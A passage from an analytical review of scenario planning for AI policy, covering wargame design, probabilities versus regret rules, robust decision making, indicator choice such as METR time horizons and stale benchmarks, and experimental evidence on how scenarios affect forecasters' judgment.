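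An umpire who knows that the sponsors hope to see inspections succeed may unintentionally favor the inspectors. Sponsors can guard against this by not telling umpires which result they want and by having two umpires independently write down each action's chance of success before anyone rolls the dice. If one regularly writes 30 percent and the other 60 for the same actions, the outcome depends mostly on which umpire was chosen. Sponsors can sometimes also remove the teams' names from the actions, although an umpire can hardly judge an embargo without knowing who is imposing it.

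Players should also record their decisions and reasons before they discuss them. At the end of a RAND exercise, the facilitator asks participants to reconsider their first response, but by then they know that an AI was responsible. A participant who had been ready to blame China may sincerely believe they had doubts. Early written answers also show whether 12 people agreed independently or two confident people persuaded the other ten. Participants influence each other in an open discussion, so the answers of a group of 12 afterward are closer to one observation than to 12.

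### Role-play as a way of forecasting

Avin and colleagues report that Kesten Green, Andreas Graefe and Armstrong tested role-play against real decisions. Both experts and novices forecast conflicts very badly when asked to imagine themselves in another person's position. Groups that took on the parties' roles and dealt with each other came much closer to what the real parties had decided. This is probably because one person can't keep track of how several people with different goals will react to each other's reactions, which role-play doesn't require anyone to do.

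Role-play may reduce errors substantially. The press release on Green and Armstrong's research reported that it cut errors by 47 percent. The same reduction would lower the 68 percent error rate of unaided experts in their test of structured analogies to 36 percent. This is a rough calculation because it combines figures from separate pieces of research.

An exercise about AI may not be as accurate, for several reasons. Researchers can only score forecasts of conflicts that have ended in a clear decision, and such conflicts may be easier to role-play than most. Whoever writes the players' briefings may know how the conflict ended and unintentionally include the details that mattered. Green and Armstrong also recommend the methods they tested, so successful tests by other researchers would be especially valuable.

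AI exercises also usually involve a chain of decisions. If players are right about each decision 64 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, they will get four in a row right only 17 percent of the time. That is far better than the 1 percent for unaided experts, who are right about each decision 32 percent of the time, but it is too low to justify trusting the final state of the world in an eight-turn game.

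Roles affect how people interpret evidence. Avin and colleagues cite experiments in which people given the same data made different forecasts depending on their role, and role-players interpreted the same briefing in ways that suited their side. This bias is probably useful when the aim is to predict a conflict, because real negotiators are biased in similar ways. It is a problem in the debrief, when organizers ask someone who has just spent two hours playing defense secretary for a neutral opinion on military options. Assigning people different roles in different runs would show how much of their advice came from the role.

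### Language models as players

Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that the newest wargames are starting to use AI. A language model could play every role in a RAND exercise hundreds of times overnight, whereas RAND schedules a run only when it is confident of getting at least ten people. This would make it easier to test how much a result depends on one detail of the briefing, such as the number of deaths or the order of the options.

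But one model playing 12 roles resembles one person doing so, and that kind of forecasting worked badly when Green and his colleagues tested it. The model's habits would also affect every run, as a mistake in the design would. Running more games with the same model wouldn't remove them, and models from different companies may share some of these habits because they were trained on similar text.

To compare models with human experts fairly, researchers would give both the same briefings and options, then compare how often each group chose each option. Suppose 60 percent of officials choose to negotiate with China and 40 percent choose to threaten it. A model that always chose negotiation would match the majority but fail to reproduce the disagreement, which was the most useful result of Two Moonshots. The researchers would also need an unpublished scenario. RAND has put its account of Robot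 Insurgency online, so a model that recommended trusted communications might have identified the need independently or might be repeating the published answer.

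## Using scenarios: probabilities, robust choices and indicators

A planner with a finished set of scenarios still has to choose a policy, and practitioners disagree about whether probabilities belong in that choice. Suppose, in an invented example, that a ministry can afford one of three policies. Policy A puts emergency inspectors into AI laboratories, B hires evaluators who can test any kind of AI system, and C helps ordinary firms adopt AI. The ministry has three scenarios for 2030, in which the automation of AI research is fast, gradual or stalled, and it scores how much good each policy would do in each:

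| Policy | Fast | Gradual | Stalled | Largest regret | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 8.4 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 6.6 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 2.7 |

*Regret* is the gap between a policy's score and the best score available in the same scenario. If automation stalls, A scores 0 and C scores 6, so a ministry that chose A has a regret of 6. B's largest regret is 3, which makes it the safest choice for a planner who refuses to use probabilities. The last column gives fast automation a weight of 0.8 and each of the other scenarios 0.1, which makes A the best choice by a wide margin.

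### The dispute over probabilities

Pierre Wack did not assign probabilities to his scenarios at Shell. Ian Wilson's team at General Electric did so at around the same time, but Wilson later adopted Wack's approach. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) lists the reasons Wack's successors have given for leaving probabilities out. Managers shown a "most likely" scenario tend to plan for that one, although an unlikely scenario may hold the greatest threat or opportunity. Numbers also make the estimates look more precise than they are. Teams can usually agree on which scenarios are plausible but rarely on how probable they are, so asking for probabilities can break up a group that was working well.

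Ramirez and colleagues, who follow the Oxford approach, go further and think it is impossible to judge what is probable under deep uncertainty. CFG decided not to assign likelihoods to its AI scenarios because it wanted policymakers to take each possibility seriously and look at the decisions that could lead to it.

Probabilities also have to add up to 1 over everything that could happen. Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Scenario Culture* that a handful of scenarios seldom covers everything, and when it doesn't, the probabilities are ill-defined. The ministry's weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 leave no probability for a war that destroys the chip factories, or for anything else the ministry hasn't thought of. It could reserve 0.2 for "none of these", but then it would need to know how well each policy does in a future that nobody has described.

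People on the other side reply that planners who withhold probabilities still use them. The scores show how. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the weights on fast, gradual and stalled automation, A's expected value exceeds B's by

3p₁ − 2p₂ − 4p₃

This is positive only if p₁ is above 0.4. A minister who picks A over B while declining to give probabilities is therefore acting as if fast automation has at least a 40 percent chance, unless the minister has some other reason for the choice. The Oxford approach starts from a similar observation with its "ghost scenario", the future that a company already assumes through its existing investments.

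Treating all scenarios as equally likely, which Millett reports as common advice, doesn't avoid the problem. With weights of one third each, B scores 5.7 and A scores 4.7. But suppose the writers split fast automation into two scenarios, one with an American leader and one with a Chinese leader, and the policies score the same in both. With four equal weights, fast automation now has a total weight of one half, and A and B tie at 6, even though the ministry has learned nothing new about AI.

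Millett bases his case for probabilities on more than 100 scenario projects. He found that teams and executives tend to favor the scenarios they find most interesting, which often reflect company culture or wishful thinking. When they have to give a number and explain it, colleagues can see those preferences and criticize them. Millett sold a method that uses probabilities, so he had an interest in this conclusion. Still, he recommends probabilities only for organizations that have enough time and money for the analysis and managers who are comfortable with such numbers. Derbyshire (2017), in *The siren call of probability*, is more doubtful and questions the widespread use of probability for thinking about the future.

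The objection that scenario sets are incomplete is a good reason not to print "30 percent" beside a detailed narrative. But someone still has to decide how to spend the money, so the objection is a weaker reason to ignore which futures are more likely.

### What a planner has to know to choose a rule

The ministry can choose between A and B without exact probabilities. If it agrees that fast automation is more than 57 percent likely, A beats B however it divides the remaining probability between the other two scenarios. If fast automation is less than 40 percent likely, B beats A. Between 40 and 57 percent, the choice depends on how the remainder is split. Two officials who put fast automation at 60 and 90 percent can therefore agree on the same budget. C is the best choice only when a stall is fairly likely and fast automation is not.

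A planner who prefers expected value also has to be sure that the scores can be averaged. Averaging is reasonable for an organization that makes many such choices and can recover from a bad one. The ministry may accept the risk of choosing A if its score of 0 stands for a wasted budget. But if the 0 stands for a disaster that the ministry could not repair, a high average over the three scenarios does little to justify choosing A, and the score should probably have been far below 0.

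A planner who uses the regret rule needs no weights but does need a sensible list of policies. Suppose the list gains a reckless policy D, which scores 14 if automation is fast and −2 otherwise. The best score under fast automation is now 14, so B's regret there rises from 3 to 7. A's largest regret is still 6, and D's is 8. Adding D therefore changes the rule's choice from B to A, even though the rule rejects D. The rule also gives a far-fetched scenario as much influence as a likely one, so the planner must be willing to defend every scenario in the set.

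### Forecasts that depend on a policy

A middle course is to forecast what would happen under each policy. Sarma and colleagues argue that leaders have made little use of forecasts partly because they cannot tell from a 20 percent chance of an event whether they can change it. They recommend conditional questions, such as how the pace of AI progress would vary with investment or diplomatic strategy.

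In a hypothetical example, forecasters give a 25 percent chance that a laboratory will hide automated research from its government for six months or more. They also give a 50 percent chance that the government will send inspectors. They might believe that the chance of concealment is 10 percent with inspectors and 40 percent without, or that it is 25 percent either way. The overall forecast is the same in both cases, but inspectors are worth paying for only in the first.

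Conditional forecasts also correct a flaw in the ministry's table, which uses the same weights for every policy. Using the same weights is fine for a small city choosing a heating system, because its choice has little effect on national energy prices. But a large government can change the pace of AI research, so policy A might make fast automation more or less likely. If so, the ministry should use different weights for A than for B.

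The first difficulty is that governments that send in inspectors may be those whose laboratories already cooperate, so forecasters might expect less secrecy with inspectors even if the inspectors have no effect. Asking forecasters to suppose that the government decides by coin toss removes this confusion. The second is that once the government has decided, nobody can score the forecast for the policy it rejected.

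Scoblic and Tetlock's *A Better Crystal Ball* (2021) proposed combining plausible scenarios with judgments of how likely they are. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman, sets out a method from RAND and Metaculus for putting that idea into practice. A team writes scenarios in the usual way, breaks each into drivers and then into observable signals, and turns the signals into questions with clear answers. Forecasters estimate probabilities for the questions whose answers would be most useful, and the team revises its scenarios as those probabilities change. If a question resolves unexpectedly, the team re-examines the assumption behind it.

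To find useful forecasting questions, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters for *Conditional Trees*, and drew up 75 questions from the interviews. They were looking for questions whose answers would substantially change the participants' minds about the risk of human extinction from AI. Two people who disagree about that risk can use such questions to find out which nearer event, if any, would bring their views closer together.

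### Starting from the policy

Climate researchers had a similar dispute. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) produced 40 scenarios from six computer models for its 2000 report on emissions, and held that nobody could assign them likelihoods. Some contributors wanted probabilities in the next assessment, arguing that without them politicians would make up their own. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) answered in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* that experts' probabilities can describe the world poorly, and that politicians tend to believe the ones that suit their existing priorities. Nakicenovic was the first author of the 2000 report, so he was partly defending his own work.

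Lempert and colleagues contrast two approaches. In "predict-then-act", experts settle the probabilities first and analysts then rank the policies. In the other, analysts start with a policy and look for the conditions under which it fails, which suits cases where people can't agree on the model, the probabilities or the values. *Robust decision making* is a computer-assisted version of this second approach. Analysts run a model many times under different assumptions and look for a policy that does reasonably well compared with its rivals across a wide range of them. They then separate out the runs where the policy did badly and describe what those runs have in common. Planners call this last step *scenario discovery*, because the description becomes the scenario.

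Suppose the ministry builds a model of policy B with five uncertain inputs: the speed of AI research, how much notice laboratories give before using a new model, how fast the ministry can hire, how much work one evaluation takes and how far the laboratories cooperate. It runs the model 1,000 times, and B does badly in 240 runs. A computer search finds that 200 of those 240 have two things in common: research runs at more than three times today's speed, and laboratories give less than three months' notice. Only 250 runs fit that description altogether. It therefore captures 83 percent of the failures, and 80 percent of the runs that fit it are failures. (All these numbers are invented.)

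The ministry now has a scenario, "fast research, short notice", that it might not have thought to write. It could respond to this scenario by requiring six months' notice by law, then run the model again with that requirement added to the policy and see what still goes wrong. CFG's team had to judge which differences between futures mattered enough to deserve their own scenario, whereas here the differences that matter are the ones that determine whether the policy works.

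The count of 240 failures depends on the range the analysts chose for each input, so it doesn't mean that B has a 24 percent chance of failing. If they had allowed research to run ten times faster instead of five, they would have counted more failures. Lempert and colleagues warn against treating such figures as facts about the world. The ministry can instead ask how likely fast research with short notice would have to be before another policy became the better choice, just as it could with the 40 and 57 percent thresholds. In an earlier study by Lempert and Michael Schlesinger, the choice between strategies for cutting emissions depended mainly on two uncertainties, the chance of severe climate damage and the chance of a highly variable climate. Most of the other things experts argued about made little difference.

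The model must contain whatever would make the policy fail. If laboratories in the model always tell the truth, for example, no number of runs will reveal a failure caused by lying. The model's inputs must be able to vary in combinations that could occur in reality, and it must be able to represent both the policy and its serious rivals so that analysts can compare them. Lempert and colleagues accept that analysts choose the models, the ranges and the policies, and they advise critics to ask which plausible ones are missing.

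Models of AI progress meet these demands unevenly. Analysts can easily vary the strength of feedback in AI research or the growth of computing power, because there are equations for both, but they have no comparable equations for how a president reacts to a secret briefing. Role-play exercises can suggest failures for modellers to add, such as compromised communications, which only one of the Robot Insurgency groups thought of. Lempert and colleagues consider predict-then-act more useful when experts understand a problem well enough to give sound probabilities, or when there is little room to hedge.

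### Choosing indicators

An *indicator* is an observable sign, chosen in advance, that events are moving towards or away from a scenario. A good indicator is tied to a single assumption, a date and an action, and somebody has the access needed to observe it.

An indicator is useful only if it is likelier in some scenarios than in others. Suppose the ministry starts with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which favor A over B by 6.8 to 6.2. It chooses a sign that has an 80 percent chance of appearing by the end of 2027 if automation is going to be fast, and a 20 percent chance otherwise. If the date passes without the sign, the weight on fast automation becomes

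(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 0.27

and B now beats A by 5.5 to 4.2. If the sign does appear, the weight rises to 0.86 and A stays ahead. A ministry that can wait for the answer before choosing has an expected score of 7.4 instead of 6.8. The difference of 0.6 is the value of the information, and the most the ministry should give up to get it, whether in monitoring costs or in harm from the delay. A sign that is equally likely in every scenario, such as another record year for spending on chips might be, is worth nothing for this choice.

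Sarma and colleagues say planners should revise scenarios with longer timelines if, for example, AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own or have substantially automated more than 50 percent of AI research. Both signs are concrete by the standards of the field, but neither has a date, and both are harder to measure than they seem.

The nearest measurement of whether agents can complete projects of several weeks is the task length that METR tracks, which it calls an agent's time horizon. In May 2026, METR updated *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which scored at least 16 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Two working weeks are 80 hours, five times as long, so an agent could reach that threshold without these tests showing it.

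Better tests would be expensive, because measuring how long a task takes a person means paying people to do it. Having three people do each of 20 tasks that take 80 hours would require 4,800 hours of skilled work. If an agent then completed 10 of the 20, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 70 percent. An agent with a time horizon of 80 hours would also fail half the projects of that length, so it would not yet be a dependable worker. Real projects also involve colleagues, changing instructions and old code, which test tasks mostly leave out.

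A planner can avoid part of this problem by setting a lower threshold, which is necessary anyway if the response takes time. Suppose the ministry needs 12 months to hire evaluators and wants them in place when agents reach a time horizon of 80 hours. If time horizons double every four months, they will double three times in those 12 months, so hiring should start when agents reach 10 hours. If they double every seven months, hiring can wait until agents reach about 24 hours. The 10-hour threshold is within the range that METR can measure, but agents have already passed it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026.

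**More than half of AI research.** Whether this threshold has been met depends on what "substantially" means. Anthropic's figures for August 2026 are well above 50 percent if close collaboration with Claude counts, about halfway to 50 percent if Claude has to lead the work, and zero if it has to work fully autonomously. A planner should choose one definition before seeing the next figure.

Outsiders also depend on the laboratories for the data. Sarma and colleagues suggest that laboratories track the number and length of experiments agents run, the share of code they write, their error rates and the kinds of problems researchers give them. But if only one company reports these figures, it may attract regulators' attention and help its competitors, so each company has a reason to wait for the others. Sarma and colleagues propose common reporting formats, which laboratories could agree on voluntarily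 or with a government's help. Until those exist, a government might do better to treat a laboratory's refusal to report as an indicator in itself.

With all four parts included, the first example might become: "If an outside evaluator finds by June 2027 that an agent completes at least half of a fixed, unpublished set of 40-hour software projects, the ministry will review within 30 days every plan that assumes agents need daily supervision." An official reading this in 2027 could tell whether the condition had been met and what to do next.

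The action in that example is a review, and some planners would want a stronger one, such as an automatic limit on training. Sarma and colleagues advise against automatic "trip wires". They note that AI systems have passed professional examinations and saturated difficult tests without any dramatic change in policy, because people disputed what each milestone meant and the right response depended on circumstances nobody had foreseen. The same history can equally be used to argue for trip wires, on the grounds that milestones change nothing unless somebody has committed to act on them. A compulsory review with a deadline is a sensible compromise for most indicators. An automatic response makes more sense when it is easy to reverse and delay would be dangerous, for example restricting access to a model that has just helped testers design a pathogen.

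The right indicator also depends on the policy. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what AI systems can do, even before release, and would base help for workers on observed effects such as job losses. They add that setting up the systems to deliver that help takes years, so a government that starts only after jobs are lost will be late.

### When indicators go stale

CFG's definitions, fixed by April 2025, show how quickly a threshold can become outdated. CFG defined a "powerful" open-weight model as one trained with more than 10²⁷ operations. The largest training run it counted for 2024, for xAI's Grok 3, used an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶. At CFG's initial growth rates, the largest run of 2025 would pass the threshold in every scenario, using between 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations in the slowest and 1.6 × 10²⁷ in the fastest. By the end of 2026, the largest run in the fastest scenario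 would use roughly five times the threshold, so an open model that passed it in 2027 might be quite ordinary.

The same threshold can also miss a dangerous model. If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, an open model trained in 2027 with about 10²⁶ operations could match one that took 10²⁷ in 2025, yet fall below a 10²⁷ threshold. A threshold relative to the leading models, such as "an open model no more than six months behind the best closed one", stays useful for longer but doesn't mark a fixed level of danger.

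Benchmarks become outdated even faster. CFG's definition of useful agents requires roughly human-level performance on all relevant tests of agency, such as GAIA and WebArena. Developers can start to target public tests like these, and the questions can leak into training data. On MMLU, a test of expert knowledge across 57 subjects, the best models went from about 43 percent in 2020 to 86 percent in 2023, close to the 90 percent of human experts. Researchers then found that GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option in MMLU 57 percent of the time, which suggests it may have seen some of the questions in training. An indicator based on reaching human level on MMLU would have been triggered in about 2023, but planners would have been unsure how much of the improvement came from leaked questions.

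CFG's measure of automated research has a different weakness. It counts a threefold speed-up even if nobody uses it, and an unused ability is very hard to observe. For its graphs CFG therefore used scores on RE-Bench, a METR test with seven research tasks. The best model of 2024 scored 0.75, and a strong human solution scores 1. CFG expected the test to stop being informative at some score below 1.7. In early 2025 it already doubted a newer model's high score, which seemed to come largely from one of the seven tasks. No score on the test corresponds to a threefold speed-up, so a planner could not tell from RE-Bench whether CFG's condition had been met.

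Sarma and colleagues' table of indicators was out of date within months. In early 2026 it described leading models as well below expert level on two tests of novel reasoning, ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath. The same review reports elsewhere that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored about 85 percent on ARC-AGI-2 by 20 February, which doesn't fit that description well. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

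Planners can reduce this problem by using several measures that will stop being useful at different times, including unpublished tests and tests with new questions every month. They should also give each indicator an expiry date, perhaps six months away, by which someone must either confirm that it still tests the assumption it was chosen for or replace it. They should set the replacement's threshold and date before anyone looks at the latest scores, since a planner who picks them afterwards can make almost any scenario appear on course.

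## What experiments show about scenarios and judgment

People write scenarios, weigh them and watch for indicators in the hope of judging better. Since the 1980s, psychologists and management researchers have partly tested whether this works, mostly by measuring how confident people are after using scenarios, how accurate their forecasts are and what they choose to do. The results conflict, and most of the participants were students.

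Researchers need to measure confidence and accuracy separately. If a forecaster gives many ranges that she thinks each have a 90 percent chance of containing the right answer, and only half of them do, she is overconfident and should widen her ranges. If 90 percent of them had contained the answer, widening them would only make her forecasts vaguer. People usually give ranges that are too narrow, so researchers tend to treat wider ranges as an improvement.

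### Do scenarios make people less sure?

*Multiple scenario development* (Schoemaker, 1993) tested how scenarios affect the ranges people give in their forecasts. Schoemaker's MBA students forecast quantities connected to a business issue of their choice, such as a profit margin or market share, and gave wider ranges after using several scenarios. Schoemaker thought that scenarios use one bias to counter another. People find detailed stories too easy to believe, as the Linda experiment showed, so several detailed stories can make several outcomes believable to someone who had expected only one.

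Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) asked psychology undergraduates to make forecasts 50 years ahead, for example of world population and the murder rate in Chicago. Students who used one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group that used none.

In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) suggest two differences that might explain the conflict. Schoemaker had no control group, so his students might have widened their ranges just because they had thought about the issue for longer. His students also knew more about their topics than a psychology student knows about murder in Chicago.

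A third possible explanation is who wrote the scenarios. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000), in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, compared five earlier studies. Confidence rose in the two where researchers supplied the scenarios and fell in the three where participants wrote their own, perhaps because people find their own scenarios more plausible and relevant. The five studies differed in other ways too, so this is a hypothesis to test. If it is right, reading *AI 2027* could make people more certain, while writing their own scenarios in a workshop could make them less certain. But the AI Futures Project warned that writers who spend months imagining one future can also become more confident in it.

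### Transport experts and 30-year investments

To test experts who make real plans, Phadnis and colleagues ran three one-day workshops at a state transport department, an ocean port and a federal agency in the United States. The agencies chose the participants, who included heads of freight companies and government planners, and told them their views would inform the agencies' long-range plans.

A few days before the workshop, each expert said whether the agency should make each of about 15 investments, such as a highway or a rail line, and how sure they were. The researchers then randomly assigned the experts to one of three or four scenarios, balancing the mix of occupations. Each group discussed its scenario, and its members used poker chips to vote for investments that would be useful in it and against those that would be wasteful. The experts then answered the same questions again. In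 the afternoon they heard about all the scenarios and answered a third time.

At the state transport department, 55 percent of 343 judgments changed between the first and last answers, but overall confidence hardly did:

| Judgments at the state transport department | Before | After all scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Highly certain | 158 | 157 |
| Somewhat certain | 133 | 120 |
| Somewhat uncertain | 47 | 58 |
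| Highly uncertain | 5 | 8 |
| In favor of the investment | 274 | 249 |

At the port, 69.5 percent of 285 judgments changed, while average confidence went from 0.811 to 0.814. The researchers used a seven-level scale there instead of a four-level one, so they could detect smaller changes.

These results count against the idea that scenarios reliably make experts more or less confident. There was no control group, so the scenarios may not have caused all the changes. Some experts would probably have changed their answers to the same questionnaire after an ordinary working day.

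The random assignment allows a better test of whether people follow the scenario they are given. Of all the judgments at the port that changed after the first scenario, 47 percent became more favorable to the investment and 53 percent became less favorable. For investments that the expert's group had found useful in its scenario, 63 percent of the changed judgments became more favorable. For those the group had found wasteful, 69 percent became less favorable.

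This evidence is weaker than it looks. Phadnis and colleagues report that each difference would arise by chance less than 1 time in 1,000, but a simple calculation from their counts puts the chance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 200. Even this calculation treats every judgment as independent, although one expert could make up to 15 of them. The experts had also just voted on the same investments in front of their colleagues, so some may have wanted to be consistent with their votes or to agree with the group.

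Still, the result matters for exercises that use a single scenario. Officials may leave more favorable to shutdown switches after a day on a rogue AI, or to subsidies after a day on a Chinese AGI program. A sponsor could then influence their recommendations by choosing the scenario. The published analysis covers only the answers given after the first scenario, so it doesn't show whether the effect fades once people have seen the others.

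Experts who started completely certain changed about 36 percent of their judgments, compared with roughly 70 percent for less certain experts at the state department. The completely certain experts may have dismissed scenarios that contradicted their views, but they also had fewer ways to change because they couldn't become more certain.

At the federal agency, 27 experts each chose a strategy for 13 types of infrastructure. The strategies ranged from committing to specific projects, the least flexible, to setting money aside for that type of infrastructure, the most flexible:

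| Strategy | Before | After all scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Least flexible | 65% | 50% |
| Second | 15% | 15% |
| Third | 12% | 23% |
| Most flexible | 7% | 11% |

Advocates of scenarios would hope for this effect. A similar choice in AI would be to prefer evaluators who can test any kind of system over inspectors who are useful only if automation is fast. However, the questionnaire included a description of how flexible each strategy was, so experts who had just spent a day discussing uncertainty could easily guess which answers would seem wise. Flexibility also has drawbacks, and half the choices were still for the least flexible strategy, perhaps because many of the experts thought the country's poor roads and ports needed specific projects immediately.

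### Scenarios that made forecasts worse

Nobody can yet say whether the transport experts' new opinions were better than their old ones. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, avoided this problem by using artificial data. They gave 68 business students in a forecasting course 20 weeks of sales figures for each of six phones and tablets. The figures varied randomly around 125 units with no trend, so the best forecast for week 21 was always 125. The students made a forecast for each product, estimated the chance that sales would fall within 5 percent of that forecast, and decided how many units to produce.

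One group saw only the figures. The others also received a short optimistic scenario and a short pessimistic one for each product, in either mild or strong language. For one phone, good reviews might raise demand, or a dispute with a supplier might reduce it.

| | No scenarios | Mild scenarios | Strong scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 23 | 23 | 22 |
| Average forecasting error, in units | 16.9 | 24.3 | 23.4 |
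| Implied standard deviation when the true value was 12.5 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| Implied standard deviation when the true value was 25 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| Expected total sales (best possible: 696) | 665 | 628 | 643 |

Forecasting software had an average error of 10.7. Students with scenarios made larger errors than those without, and their production plans were worse as a result. Scenarios also did not reduce overconfidence. The standard deviations in the table, calculated from the probabilities the students gave, measure how widely they expected sales to vary. In every group, these standard deviations were far too small and hardly increased when sales varied twice as much.

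Goodwin and colleagues attribute the errors to how people combine scenarios with recent data. People tend to give too much weight to the latest figure. When it was high, the students seem to have focused on the optimistic scenario, which agreed with it, and discounted the pessimistic one. When it was low, they seem to have done the reverse. In the researchers' statistical model, when the last figure in the steadier series was 20 units above average, students without scenarios forecast about 21 units too high and students with scenarios about 30 units too high. Students with scenarios expected sales to keep moving in the same direction rather than stay at the latest level.

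This explanation fits the data, but the experiment didn't test it directly, because nobody recorded which scenario each student was thinking about. The experiment also put scenarios at an unusual disadvantage, because the ones it used contained no useful information. A real report of a dispute with a supplier is a reason to change a sales forecast, but in this experiment the students could do no better than ignore such a report.

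The same mechanism could lead people who have read contrasting accounts of AI to overreact to the latest news. After an impressive model release, they may find *AI 2027* convincing and forget the case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*. After a disappointing release, they may do the reverse.

Goodwin and colleagues suggest having separate groups work on the optimistic and pessimistic scenarios so that neither gets ignored. That might work, but the transport experts tended to follow the scenario they were assigned, so someone would still have to combine two slanted sets of forecasts.

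The students rated the scenarios above 4 out of 5 for usefulness in forecasting, even though the scenarios had made their forecasts worse. Organizers who judge an AI exercise by its feedback forms could likewise think it helped when it did not. In an earlier experiment by Schnaars and Topol (1987), scenarios also made people more confident in their sales forecasts without making the forecasts more accurate.

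### When people ignore the bad scenario

People may also ignore a scenario because they don't like it. Newby-Clark and colleagues asked 78 students to write a best-case, worst-case or realistic account of how they would finish a real assignment due within three weeks. The worst-case accounts included nearly six problems on average, while the realistic ones included about one for every two students.

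All three groups then gave similar predictions of when they would actually finish, so writing down everything that could go wrong had made no difference to the predictions. On average, they expected to finish 1.35 days before the deadline, but they finished almost exactly at the deadline. No one had expected to miss it, and 20 percent did.

In another experiment, students who wrote both a best and a worst case, in either order, were no more accurate than students who wrote neither. The dates in their worst cases were closer to the actual dates than those in their best cases. Even believable pessimistic scenarios had little effect on people's predictions of their own completion times, but people did take such scenarios into account when they predicted how long someone else would take.

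AI laboratories may have the same difficulty with their own plans. A safety team could write an excellent account of how testing might fall behind and then schedule the release as if it won't. If the student results carry over, an outsider who reads the same account should predict the timing more accurately. A laboratory has more at stake than a student with an essay, which could make its staff either more careful or more attached to the optimistic schedule.

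People can also be slow to change their minds when events contradict them. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins describes how Philip Tetlock compared how much political experts changed their beliefs with how much the rules of probability required. After a surprise, "foxes", who draw on many ideas, made about 59 percent of the required change. "Hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea, made about 19 percent, and in some exercises they changed their beliefs in the wrong direction.

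Differences of this size could change a policy decision. In the invented ministry example, a missing sign should reduce the probability of fast automation from 60 percent to 27 percent, which makes flexible evaluators a better choice than emergency inspectors. An official who makes 59 percent of that change reaches 41 percent and also chooses the evaluators, but one who makes 19 percent of it reaches 54 percent and still chooses the inspectors. (Both calculations split the remaining probability equally between gradual and stalled automation.) Indicators may therefore be of little use unless planners calculate the new probabilities instead of adjusting them intuitively.

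### Training in scenarios and training in probability

The largest test of scenario thinking comes from the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock and Barbara Mellers's team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by American intelligence. In the first year, the team randomly assigned about 1,600 people to scenario training, probability training or no training (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). Each course took about 45 minutes.

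Scenario training taught people to imagine more futures, use decision trees and avoid incoherent stories. Probability training taught them to check how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Participants then forecast world events, such as whether the Italian prime minister Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a certain date.

The project used the original Brier score, which runs from 0 to 2, so someone who answers 50 percent to every yes-or-no question gets 0.5 instead of 0.25. These are the first-year averages for forecasts made in the first and last week of each question:

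| Training | Alone, first week | Alone, last week | In a team, first week | In a team, last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Scenario | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Overall, people given scenario training did slightly better than people given none, by roughly a fifth of a standard deviation, and people given probability training did better still. The advantage of probability training over scenario training is less certain. A gap that large would arise by chance about 2.6 percent of the time, and the two kinds of training did equally well among people who worked alone and answered more than 30 questions.

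This is the best evidence that scenario thinking can make forecasts more accurate, because the project had random assignment, a control group and real events. But the participants took a lesson in disciplined thinking, which is different from reading a vivid narrative. The lesson included a rule of probability, that the chances of mutually exclusive outcomes can't add up to more than 100 percent.

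People can easily break that rule when they judge scenarios one at a time. In an invented example, an official reads three persuasive accounts and gives fast automation a 50 percent chance, gradual automation 40 percent and a stall 40 percent, for a total of 130 percent. Dividing each figure by 1.3 gives about 38, 31 and 31 percent, which add up to 100. The official should also reconsider each estimate, since one may have been more inflated than the others.

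There is stronger evidence that probability training reduces overconfidence. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analyzed nearly 500,000 forecasts that 2,860 people in the same project made over three years. Forecasters were overconfident by only about 3 percentage points on average. An hour of probability training halved overconfidence over the following year, and training combined with teamwork reduced it to about 1 point. Unlike participants in a one-day AI exercise, these forecasters also practiced regularly and saw their scores.

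A team that wants better probabilities should therefore start with probability training. But scenario planners claim that one of the main benefits of scenarios is helping people think of important events they might otherwise miss. The tournament didn't test this, because the organizers supplied all the questions and nobody earned points for thinking of an event that wasn't on the list.

### Framing, decision style and company profits

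Meissner and Wulf (2013) studied *framing bias*, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, an official might approve a safety test that "catches 90 percent of dangerous models" but reject one that "misses 10 percent". According to Phadnis and colleagues, using scenarios reduced this bias in the experiment and raised participants' ratings of the quality of their own decisions. The framing result is more convincing than the quality result, which relies on students rating themselves, because Goodwin's students had also rated scenarios highly.

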